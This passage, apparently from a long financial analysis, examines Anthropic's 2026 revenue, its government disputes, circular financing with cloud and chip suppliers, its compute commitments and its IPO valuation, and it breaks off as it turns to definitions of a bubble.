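Anthropic may also choose to turn some paying customers away. In the first nine months, it received $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, or 5% to 7% of its revenue, from customers it later found breaking its rules. Cutting them all off would cost more per quarter than the third quarter's price cuts did. The loss would be smaller while compute is scarce, because Anthropic could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

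### Do business users gain more than they spend?

Companies will keep paying if Claude earns or saves them more than it costs, and the evidence on this is mixed. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy. Benaich reports that nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 37% credited it with any positive effect on operating profit.

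This is a weak result for a technology in such wide use, but it does not mean that AI failed for the other 63%, some of whom may not have measured the effect or may have started only recently. The 37% may also overstate the benefit, because respondents were giving an opinion about what caused their profits, and the figure includes gains too small to cover the cost of a large rollout.

Opinions about AI's benefits can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 experiment with software developers showed. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. In the later repeat, with newer tools, they really were almost 20% faster. Because METR assigned tasks at random, its results are better evidence of cause than McKinsey's, but they cover only a few programmers and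 measure time, not profit.

Companies themselves report much larger gains. The consulting firm PwC reported cutting an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, according to Sacra. PwC sells services built on Claude, so it had a strong incentive to publicize its best case, and shortening a process does not necessarily reduce its cost.

None of these results comes close to justifying what the heaviest users spend. The median firm in Ramp's top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, or about $122,000 a year at that rate. Even if a developer who costs $200,000 a year did nothing but write code, saving a fifth of that time would be worth only $40,000. These firms must be getting something other than faster coding from their staff. Some may have agents doing work they would otherwise hire people for. Others are probably building Claude into products they sell, in which case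 their bill grows with their sales. Their spending would then last only as long as their customers or investors kept paying them.

The most promising change is customer service's growing share of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department, which rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Engineering teams still accounted for 72% in October, but their spending had fallen since the summer. He doubts that customer service alone can replace the growth from coding, because fast, cheap models often suit that work better than Anthropic's most expensive ones. He also expects SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, to put more pressure on prices. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month.

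### The Pentagon dispute

Customers may also stop buying Claude because the government tells them to. During the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Trump administration moved in late February and early March to cut Anthropic off from federal agencies and defense contractors. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Anthropic said this could jeopardize billions of dollars in revenue.

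The threat to Anthropic's revenue went well beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose platforms bring in nearly half of that revenue, are also defense contractors. A ban that stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic, even on civilian work, could have closed its most important sales channels.

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the District Court ruled the measures unlawful in August. Nolan reported that in October the prospectus still listed the legal fight with the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) among the company's risks.

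The accounts show no loss of sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.5 billion in February to roughly $2.3 billion in March and more than doubled in the second quarter. Growth elsewhere was so fast that these totals could hide lost government contracts, or contractors that quietly chose another supplier. Investors put in another $65 billion in May, although the finance chief had told the court that the dispute put their confidence at risk.

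Anthropic may even have gained customers from the dispute. The share of Ramp's businesses paying the company rose by 2.8 percentage points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.2 in March. Axios reported that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI by this measure for the first time. Kharazian suggested that some buyers may have switched in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. But the monthly gains were already getting larger before the dispute came to a head, so any benefit was probably modest.

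### The June order

In June the government went further and made Anthropic withdraw products from every customer. Anthropic shut down its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with an export-control order issued under national security powers, according to 凤凰网's *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026). It later released both models again.

The interruption must have lost Anthropic some sales, as Fable is among its most expensive models. The current version, Fable 5.1, has a list price per token two and a half times that of Opus 5.5. The interruption might also help explain why second-quarter revenue was slightly below what the run rates implied. It had no lasting effect, however, because the run rate still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by the end of July. Customers who lost access to Fable could use Opus instead, and many also had an account with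 OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) asked in mid-June whether a valuation of nearly $1 trillion fully accounted for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. The August court ruling concerned the Pentagon dispute and gives Anthropic no obvious protection against another export-control order. Even a few days without Claude could be expensive for businesses that run their customer service or their own software on it, so the June order gave them a practical reason to keep a second supplier ready, whatever they thought of Claude's quality.

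## Suppliers that are also investors and sellers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing capacity and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they also buy Claude for their own use or products. Nvidia owns shares too, and many of the data centers Anthropic rents use Nvidia chips. Critics worry that the money these four invest comes back to them as sales or to Anthropic as revenue. Only money that comes back to Anthropic would affect the March run rate.

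### What each company invests and sells

| | Invested in Anthropic | Further funding promised | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Sells Claude to its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $18 billion by June 2026 | Up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Yes |
| Google | About $10 billion in 2026, plus earlier investments | Up to $20 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Up to $5 billion | None reported | $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | Yes |
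| Nvidia | Up to $10 billion | None reported | None reported; Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from other companies | No |

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025 and bought $10 billion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon will invest the remaining $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

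Google provided its $10 billion under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but Google can postpone part of that funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest in Anthropic as part of a joint deal in November 2025, and the February funding round included part of that money. Nvidia benefits mostly through chip orders from other companies. For example, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI on computing capacity that uses Nvidia chips.

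*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum purchases Anthropic has agreed to make. Anthropic owes these sums even if it uses less capacity than it expected, although it can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. It also expects to pay several providers, including Google, $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031.

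Anthropic has promised to buy far more from these companies than they have invested. Its minimum purchases from Amazon are about six times what Amazon had invested by June, and those from Microsoft about nine times Microsoft's pledge. Even if Amazon invests the other $15 billion, its investments will cover only 30% of what Anthropic must spend with it. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

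### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, discusses a prominent example. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI to help pay for data centers, and OpenAI agreed to fill them with Nvidia chips.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company. The AI company uses the money to order $10 billion of chips, which cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make.

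| | Chipmaker | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Pays $10 billion | Receives $10 billion |
| Chip order | Receives $10 billion | Pays $10 billion |
| Increase in revenue | $10 billion | None |
| Effect on profit | Up $6 billion | Down as the chips lose value |
| What it ends up with | Shares bought for $10 billion | Chips bought for $10 billion |

The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, but has $4 billion less cash. In effect, it has swapped chips that cost $4 billion to make for shares in its customer. The shares are a good investment if the AI company does well, but if it fails, the chipmaker has to write off all $10 billion of them, turning its $6 billion profit into a $4 billion loss.

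The AI company's revenue has not changed. As in Anthropic's case, the chipmaker could inflate that revenue only by also buying the AI company's models for its own use.

Circular deals are common among AI firms. The Bank for International Settlements studied 972 investments involving 1,246 AI firms. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, reports that 55.2% of the money AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In 16.1% of the investments between AI firms, one company also supplied the other. These deals made up 46.4% of the money, so the largest investments were much more likely to be circular.

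Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. That was about $2.7 billion more than its revenue, so even if all its revenue had gone on compute, more than a third of the bill would have had to be paid with other money. Amazon and Google were among both its investors and its suppliers, so Anthropic probably paid for some of what it bought from them with money they had invested.

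By the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute costs by $1.3 billion, so it no longer needed investors' money to pay its suppliers for compute. At the end of June it still had nearly all the money it had ever raised, so it had not yet spent most of what its suppliers invested in 2026. It could still spend that money with them later, as its large purchase commitments fall due.

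Suppliers' reported profits can also rise without any new orders, because the stakes they hold in Anthropic gain value when its valuation increases. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares. At the end of September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, about 13 times the $18 billion it had invested by June. Investors who judge Amazon by its total profit are therefore partly relying on Anthropic's valuation.

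### How much the investors buy for themselves

Anthropic doesn't disclose in its prospectus how much revenue comes from its investors' own use of Claude. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Adding it Up* that the prospectus's sections on major shareholders and related parties cover holders of voting shares, while the suppliers hold nonvoting stock. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this stock as "primarily strategic business partners". Neither Amazon nor Google appears in those sections, although Amazon can own up to 12% of the company and Google up to 14.99%, and each can waive its own limit.

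The best available figure is for Microsoft. In January 2026, Holmes, Muppidi and Perloff, in *Microsoft's Spending on Anthropic AI Is on Pace to Hit $500 Million*, cited a person with direct knowledge who said Microsoft was on pace to spend nearly $500 million a year on Claude for its own products. These include the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and parts of Office. The figure excludes Claude sales to Microsoft's cloud customers. Microsoft encourages those sales by counting them towards its sales staff's targets, according to The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers*.

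A draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September showed that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $550 million. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程浅, 2026) reports that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If the guess about GitHub is right, Microsoft spent a little more than the January report suggested.

Microsoft spending of $500 million a year would be less than 3% of Anthropic's $19 billion run rate. But Anthropic's sales doubled over January and February, and Microsoft may have been buying more by then. If Microsoft's spending had grown as fast as Anthropic's total sales since the end of 2025, it would have reached about $1.1 billion a year, or 5% to 6% of the run rate.

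There are no comparable figures for Amazon, Google or Nvidia, but the customer data in the prospectus limits the four companies' total. Anthropic's five largest customers provided roughly 29% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. These figures must count the companies that use Claude, not the platforms that resell it, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft together made 48% of sales, yet no single customer exceeded 10% of revenue over the first nine months. Four customers can't spend more than the five largest, so the four investors' own use was at most about 29% of revenue.

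At that share, the four investors' own use would have made up $5.5 billion of the $19 billion run rate, with the other $13.5 billion coming from everyone else. The investors' true amount was probably much lower. It could have come close to $5.5 billion only if all four were among the five largest customers, and Cursor, which is not one of the four, was very likely among the largest.

Even this spending is not necessarily circular. Microsoft added Claude to GitHub Copilot in 2024 and to Office in September 2025, before it agreed to invest. Its product managers had found that Claude Sonnet 4 did better than OpenAI's models at some tasks, such as making polished slides, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*. Microsoft also charges its own customers for Copilot, so outside businesses bear part of the cost. In the spring of 2026, it cut back its employees'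 use of Claude Code while continuing to offer Claude to customers, Windows Central reported. Microsoft would have had little reason to cut that use if it were trying to prop up Anthropic's sales.

PYMNTS reported that Microsoft planned to buy Claude for use in Office through Amazon's cloud. Sales through one investor's platform can therefore include purchases by another investor, so the platforms' share of sales doesn't show how much demand comes from outside customers rather than the investors themselves.

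Money could also circulate less directly, through start-ups. If Google or Nvidia invests in a software company that then spends the money on Claude, Anthropic's revenue rises without the investor appearing as a customer. Many of Anthropic's heaviest users are venture-backed, so this probably happens to some extent, but no one has published an estimate. But the start-up has to choose Claude over rival models, and it can keep paying only if it finds customers or raises more money.

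### Telecom companies that borrowed from their suppliers

Lee reports that the Bank for International Settlements compared today's deals to vendor financing in the telecom boom around 2000. Equipment makers lent money to new phone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by 2000, more than a quarter of its yearly sales.

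One of those customers was Winstar, a young company that provided phone and internet service to offices. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. When Lucent refused to lend more in April 2001, Winstar could not pay its debts and went bankrupt. A US appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had pressed Winstar into buying equipment it did not yet need so that Lucent could report the sales. Critics of circular financing fear this kind of inflated revenue, which in this case appeared in the supplier's accounts.

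When companies like Winstar failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future orders. Bankrupt companies' equipment also came onto the market at low prices, which made new equipment harder to sell. Lucent's yearly revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Creditors recovered what they could before shareholders received anything. Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, expects lenders to come first again if the AI boom ends badly.

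The main difference between Anthropic and Winstar is that Anthropic's customers already pay it more than its computing costs, while Winstar was still borrowing to build a network for customers it hoped to win. Anthropic's largest backers can also afford to lose more than Lucent could. The $15 billion that Amazon has yet to invest is about 2% of Amazon's yearly revenue. Amazon and Google have put most of their money into shares, which Anthropic never has to repay, so it could not default on that money in a bad year.

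Broadcom's deal with Anthropic is much closer to Lucent's. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in promissory notes, Rijo reports. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay the rent, not to draw cash. They normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years if Anthropic paid nothing back. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest.

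The $42 billion is about two-thirds of Broadcom's 2025 financial year revenue, a much larger share than Lucent's promises to all its customers were of Lucent's revenue. But Broadcom's sales are growing quickly, and Anthropic may never use the full amount. It had more than $130 billion in cash and investments at the end of September, so it had little need to borrow at 9%.

Outside lenders may share this risk. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom would protect the senior lenders against part of any fall in the chips' value. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips had lost much of their value, Broadcom and the lenders would bear the losses.

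### Why companies make these deals

Chips and power are scarce, and suppliers need to know that a buyer will still be there when a data center opens. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic scrambled for capacity in 2026 because it had underestimated demand for Claude Code and Cowork. A supplier's investment gives Anthropic money to commit to purchases early, and those commitments give the supplier a reason to build. A supplier that owns shares in Anthropic also loses money if it delivers late and Anthropic has to turn customers away.

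TradeIdea's *The AI Boom Is Financing Its Own Demand* (2026) criticizes such deals but accepts that they can make sense early in a technology's life. Its test is whether the customer can eventually pay for the equipment with money from independent buyers. Anthropic passed that test for its compute costs in the first nine months of 2026, but most of its purchase commitments are for later years.

These deals share risk only if the companies don't all get into trouble at the same time, but they easily could, because they are relying on the same forecast of demand for AI. Google, for example, can postpone its funding if Anthropic's revenue falls short, which is when Anthropic would need it most. In a downturn, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would fall in value, and Amazon might not receive all of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend, which makes up about 19% of the order backlog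 at Amazon's cloud business.

Anthropic's contracts are much larger relative to revenue for some suppliers than for others. Cape Fear Advisors compared one year's payments under each contract with the supplier's total revenue. The share was 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Alphabet (Google's parent), 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. From early 2027, either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could quickly lose a large part of its sales if Anthropic needed less capacity.

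Many suppliers also depend on OpenAI. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted signed contracts for AI computing and found that the two companies accounted for 89% of their total value. The total includes some contracts at their maximum value, so actual spending could be much lower. Nvidia has also tied itself more closely to its customers. Lee reports that its shareholdings in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, and that in August it guaranteed up to $105 billion of costs for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. In September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that circular arrangements like these could increase losses.

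## Can revenue cover the computing commitments and the share price?

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute. That was about eleven times its October revenue run rate of $81 billion. Rijo reported a total of $895.4 billion from the amendment of 2 November, and the company added $5.5 billion eight days later. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers were under contract to pay it $13.8 billion, about $1 for every $65 it had promised to spend.

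Anthropic's computing bills run until 2045, but about half fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

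Anthropic's computing commitments through the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year. The low annual average after 2030 doesn't mean the burden will ease, because Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts before then.

### What Anthropic could cancel, postpone or rent out

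In October Tully counted $630 billion in seven of the contracts, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of that amount. It has some way to get out of the other $190 billion or so, most of which is probably in the SpaceX agreements. Anthropic can end those at short notice from early 2027, and ending the one that costs $1.25 billion a month would save $15 billion a year. But SpaceX has the same right, and would be most tempted to use it when compute was scarce and another customer would pay more.

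Other contracts last much longer. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic has leased about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky campus from TeraWulf, a data center company, for twenty years, and that TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028.

Construction delays would postpone part of the $900.9 billion bill, because it includes leases that have not begun and tenants usually start paying only when the landlord hands over the building. Delays would also postpone the revenue Anthropic hoped to earn from the capacity. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under construction, and what late delivery would cost.

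Anthropic has more control over its payments to Broadcom. Its rent comes to about $125.2 billion over five years, and it could defer up to a third of that by paying in promissory notes.

Renting out spare capacity would not help Anthropic much in a slump, because it would be competing for customers with the cloud companies it rents from.

Anthropic also plans to own more of its equipment. Normally a supplier such as Microsoft buys the chips and other gear, which make up around 80% of a data center's cost, and rents the computing capacity to Anthropic. Tully reports that in some cases Anthropic will now buy the chips itself and equip dedicated centers that other companies operate. It would avoid the supplier's markup on that equipment, but would need the cash up front and bear the loss if the chips became outdated early. Any chips it hasn't yet ordered would add to the $900.9 billion. EconoTimes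 reports that Anthropic will also pay for the fuel at planned gas-powered data centers.

### The revenue needed by 2030

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's pace, it would total $344 billion by the end of 2030, about $107 billion less than the compute commitments alone. In a passage of the prospectus quoted by Kahn, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

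How rapidly depends on how much of each dollar is available for compute. In the third quarter compute took 58% of revenue and the adjusted operating margin was 15%, so the remaining cash costs took about 27%. If those costs stay at 27%, Anthropic breaks even on the adjusted measure when compute takes 73%. The revenue it needs is then the $451.6 billion divided by compute's share. For revenue that grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, the total over *T* years is:

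total revenue = starting yearly pace × (*G*^*T* − 1) ÷ ln *G*

The table starts from $81 billion and uses 4.25 years.

| Adjusted margin | Compute's share of revenue | Total revenue needed by end of 2030 | Yearly growth needed | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | $619 billion | 29% | $210 billion |
| 15% | 58% | $779 billion | 41% | $295 billion |
| 30% | 43% | $1,050 billion | 57% | $448 billion |

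Anthropic has been growing faster than these rates. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about as much as the table shows it needs in a year. Goldman Sachs also expects a faster start, with a forecast of $136 billion in revenue for 2027, whereas even 57% growth would bring in only about $115 billion that year. If Goldman is right, revenue would have to grow 7% a year from 2028 to 2030 for Anthropic to break even, 23% for a 15% margin and 45% for a 30% margin.

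The table probably understates the requirement, because it assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already reserved, and a fivefold increase in sales might need more. The adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for close to $200 billion of annual sales by the end of the decade, slightly less than the $210 billion needed to break even. That target looks outdated if revenue reaches $136 billion in 2027.

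The coming year may be the tightest. Goldman's forecasts imply revenue of about $110 billion from October 2026 to September 2027. The $70.7 billion of commitments due in that period equals about 65% of that revenue, compared with the 58% spent on compute in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because a payment made in one year can be recorded as a cost in another, but it gives little reason to expect wider margins soon.

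At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic tries to avoid overcommitting by planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, EconoTimes reported. That means it expected sales to beat the plan about nine times out of ten. He said this before Anthropic signed many of its present contracts. If the company still applies the rule, even its pessimistic forecast must include several more years of solid growth.

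### How long the cash would last

Anthropic had more than $130 billion of cash and investments at the end of September. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion. Roughly $79 billion of that should have gone to the company, after $2 billion for existing holders, who had planned to sell about 23.6 million shares, and about half a billion for the underwriters. Seven suppliers also agreed to buy $26.0 billion of shares at the listing price, led by Google and Nvidia with $10 billion each, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The September balance, the company's listing proceeds and the supplier purchases total about $235 billion.

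The further $35 billion that Amazon and Google have promised is less certain, because both attached conditions to it.

The $235 billion would cover just over half of the commitments to the end of 2030. If growth stopped completely, with revenue at $81 billion a year and other cash costs at $22 billion, Anthropic would have $59 billion a year for compute. It would fall short of its commitments by about $47 billion a year, or $200 billion by the end of 2030. It could pay that from its cash and have about $35 billion left, before counting interest or savings from any contracts it managed to cancel.

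A fall in sales would be much more dangerous. If revenue dropped to about $73 billion a year, only 10% below October's pace, and other costs did not fall with it, Anthropic would run out of cash by the end of 2030 with the same commitments. Price cuts could lower revenue that much even if customers used as many tokens as before. Anthropic would have several years to cut other spending, raise money or renegotiate the commitments, but the suppliers' share prices and order books would depend on those commitments.

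### A higher valuation at a lower multiple

Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in late May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, two and a half times February's. A few days later the company announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, according to Particle News. The listing price of $83 then gave it a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

That last figure depends on which shares are counted. Cape Fear Advisors found 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, worth $1.10 trillion at $83 each. The total rises to 18.1 billion shares, worth $1.51 trillion, if it includes those Anthropic may have to issue later, mainly to employees and Amazon. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) calls this the fully diluted valuation. It compares better with the earlier rounds, because private companies' valuations normally include such shares.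 It also matters more to buyers, whose stake shrinks as Anthropic issues them.

| | Valuation | Latest run rate | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Listing price, 18 November | $1,510 billion | $81 billion | 19 |

Between February and November the valuation rose fourfold and the run rate almost sixfold, so sales growth can account for the whole increase in valuation. About $170 billion of that increase was new cash from the May round, the listing and the suppliers. A dollar of revenue was also worth more by the autumn, because compute's share of revenue fell from 72% in the first quarter to 58% in the third.

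A lower multiple doesn't make the shares a better bargain, however, if the fast growth is over. The February price was about seven times the $52 billion of revenue that Goldman later forecast for 2026, while the listing price was eleven times Goldman's forecast for 2027. Relative to forecast revenue, the shares had become more expensive. February's investors could not have known how quickly revenue would grow. Anthropic's base-case target at the time was a $20 billion run rate by the end of the year, and the February price of $380 billion was 19 times that.

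Valued like an established company's, Anthropic's current sales would support less than half of its listing valuation. In late October Alphabet's shares traded at 8.36 times revenue and Meta's at 6.66 times, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At those multiples Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would be worth $540 billion to $680 billion. The remaining 55% to 64% of the listing valuation was payment for growth that had yet to happen. Cape Fear Advisors put the equivalent share at 56% to 65% for Facebook when it listed in 2012, and at close to zero for Amazon in 1997.

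### The listing

Anthropic's listing price was above its planned range but lower than some backers had hoped. In August, several investors expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, Gerut (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times. By mid-October, people at an investor meeting were discussing around $1.5 trillion, and some were disappointed that growth had slowed. Anthropic then set a range of $70 to $78 a share, and on 18 November it priced the offering at $83 (Oreskovic, 2026).

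Anthropic also sold more shares than planned. Manasvi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO breaks records, raises $81.3 billion at $83 per share*, describes the offering as the largest ever. At $83 per share, $81.3 billion is about 980 million shares, compared with 825 million in the previous day's filing.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50. They fell to around $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). American share indexes hit seven-month lows that day. Scripps News' *US stocks waver as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell again the next day. The following week they dropped as low as $73.85, a third below the opening trade, before recovering to close at $106.45 on 30 November,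 according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

The shares rose 8.3% to a record close on 3 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). The next morning they reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 in New York, down 5.45% on the day, according to its *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). At $114.44, the fully diluted valuation is about $2.1 trillion, or 26 times October's run rate. Within about two weeks of trading, the multiple had risen most of the way back to its February level of 27.

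Anthropic had published its third-quarter accounts and October run rate before any of these trades, so the swings mostly reflect changing opinions about the future. A small supply of shares may have made the swings larger. The offering was only about 7% of the shares outstanding, and early investors and employees often have to wait months to sell theirs. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thought insider sales and the end of these lock-up periods could determine whether the price stayed above $100.

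### What a buyer at $83 could earn

A buyer's return depends on how large Anthropic becomes and what investors will then pay for each dollar of its sales. The calculation below follows a buyer from the listing to late 2036:

yearly return = (revenue in 2036 × revenue multiple in 2036 ÷ 1.10 ÷ $1.51 trillion)^(1/10) − 1

The 1.10 assumes that Anthropic issues 1% more shares each year, beyond those already in the diluted count. Anthropic pays no dividend in the example.

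On the slow path, revenue reaches $200 billion in 2030, the ambition Fortune reported. On the fast path, it reaches $450 billion, about the amount needed to cover the commitments at a 30% margin. Revenue then grows 10% a year on both paths, reaching $354 billion on the slow path and $797 billion on the fast path in 2036.

The multiple at the end depends on a guess about profit. A company with a 30% net profit margin and shares trading at 25 times earnings is worth 7.5 times its revenue. This is midway between Alphabet's and Meta's multiples in October. At a 20% margin and 20 times earnings, it is worth four times its revenue.

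| | Worth 7.5 times revenue in 2036 | Worth 4 times revenue in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 4.8% a year, share price $132 | −1.6% a year, share price $71 |
| Fast path | 13.6% a year, share price $298 | 6.7% a year, share price $159 |

A ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). On the slow path, even a very profitable Anthropic would return slightly less than the bond, although its revenue would have more than quadrupled. Only the fast path with high profits would return much more than the bond to compensate investors for the risk.

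The slow path is also hard to reconcile with high profits. If revenue reached $200 billion in 2030, the compute commitments would absorb roughly all the cash the business generated up to then. Anthropic would then have to go from breaking even to a 30% net margin in six years. That could happen if compute kept getting cheaper and competitors did not force Anthropic to pass the savings on to customers.

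Cape Fear Advisors ran a similar calculation in October for a valuation of $2 trillion and found a return of 2.2% to 4.5% a year after a slow start and 11.4% to 13.9% after a fast one. At the listing valuation of $1.51 trillion, the same assumptions give about 5% to 7.5% after a slow start and 15% to 17% after a fast one. These returns are higher than the table's mainly because the model assumes revenue grows at Alphabet's best ten-year pace, roughly 18% a year, for most of the decade. The slow start now looks too pessimistic, because it assumed revenue of $82 billion for 2027, almost no growth from October's pace. Such a stall is still possible, since Xinhua reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

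In June, PitchBook calculated that the May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the requirement rises in proportion to the price, the listing valuation would require $540 billion to $700 billion in revenue that year. Even if revenue reached Goldman's figure of $136 billion in 2027, it would then have to grow by 58% to 73% a year for three years. Paying for the computing commitments requires far less growth, so Anthropic could meet all of them and still not grow enough to support the listing valuation.

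People who bought at $114.44 on 4 December need even more growth. At the higher ending multiple, they would earn about 10% a year on the fast path and 1.5% on the slow one.

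## What a bubble is and how this boom compares with earlier ones

People who bought Anthropic's shares in December 2026 may have paid too much, but whether they bought into a bubble depends on what the word means. The textbook definition compares a share's price with the profits its owner can expect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, use a version of it that in essence splits the price into two parts:

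price = value today of all expected payments to shareholders + bubble

Suppose a share sells for $100 and the payments its owner can expect are worth $80. The other $20 is the bubble. The company will never pay out that $20, so a buyer who understands this will hold the share only in the hope of selling it to someone else. If investors want a return of 10% a year, they must expect the $20 to grow to $22 after a year and to about $52 after ten.

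Under another definition, a bubble exists when people buy mainly to resell, whatever they think the asset is worth. Under a third, based only on prices, a bubble exists when they rise at an accelerating pace that can't last. All three definitions fit the example, but they don't always apply together. Investors who overestimate a company's profits will overpay even if they never plan to sell, and a share price can accelerate because profits do.

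Much of the argument over Anthropic's run rate comes from people using the word "bubble" differently. The writers who changed sides in the spring pointed to paying customers. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks nothing supports the prices, but not to Brightman, who accepts the sales and asks whether data centers will ever earn back their cost. Gensler's claim that AI is "already a bubble" rests on a pattern in which investment surges, levels off and then shrinks. He could be right even if every AI share were fairly priced on what investors know now. Zitron mostly attacks the revenue figures. Anthropic's accounts answered much of his criticism, but they don't show what the shares are worth.

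The $19 billion run rate was evidence that customers were buying. Under the textbook definition, this matters only to the extent that it improves profit forecasts, which still vary widely. Under the assumptions used earlier, a buyer at the listing price would get a yearly return of anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 14%. The run rate doesn't indicate why investors bought the shares.

### Testing prices for a bubble

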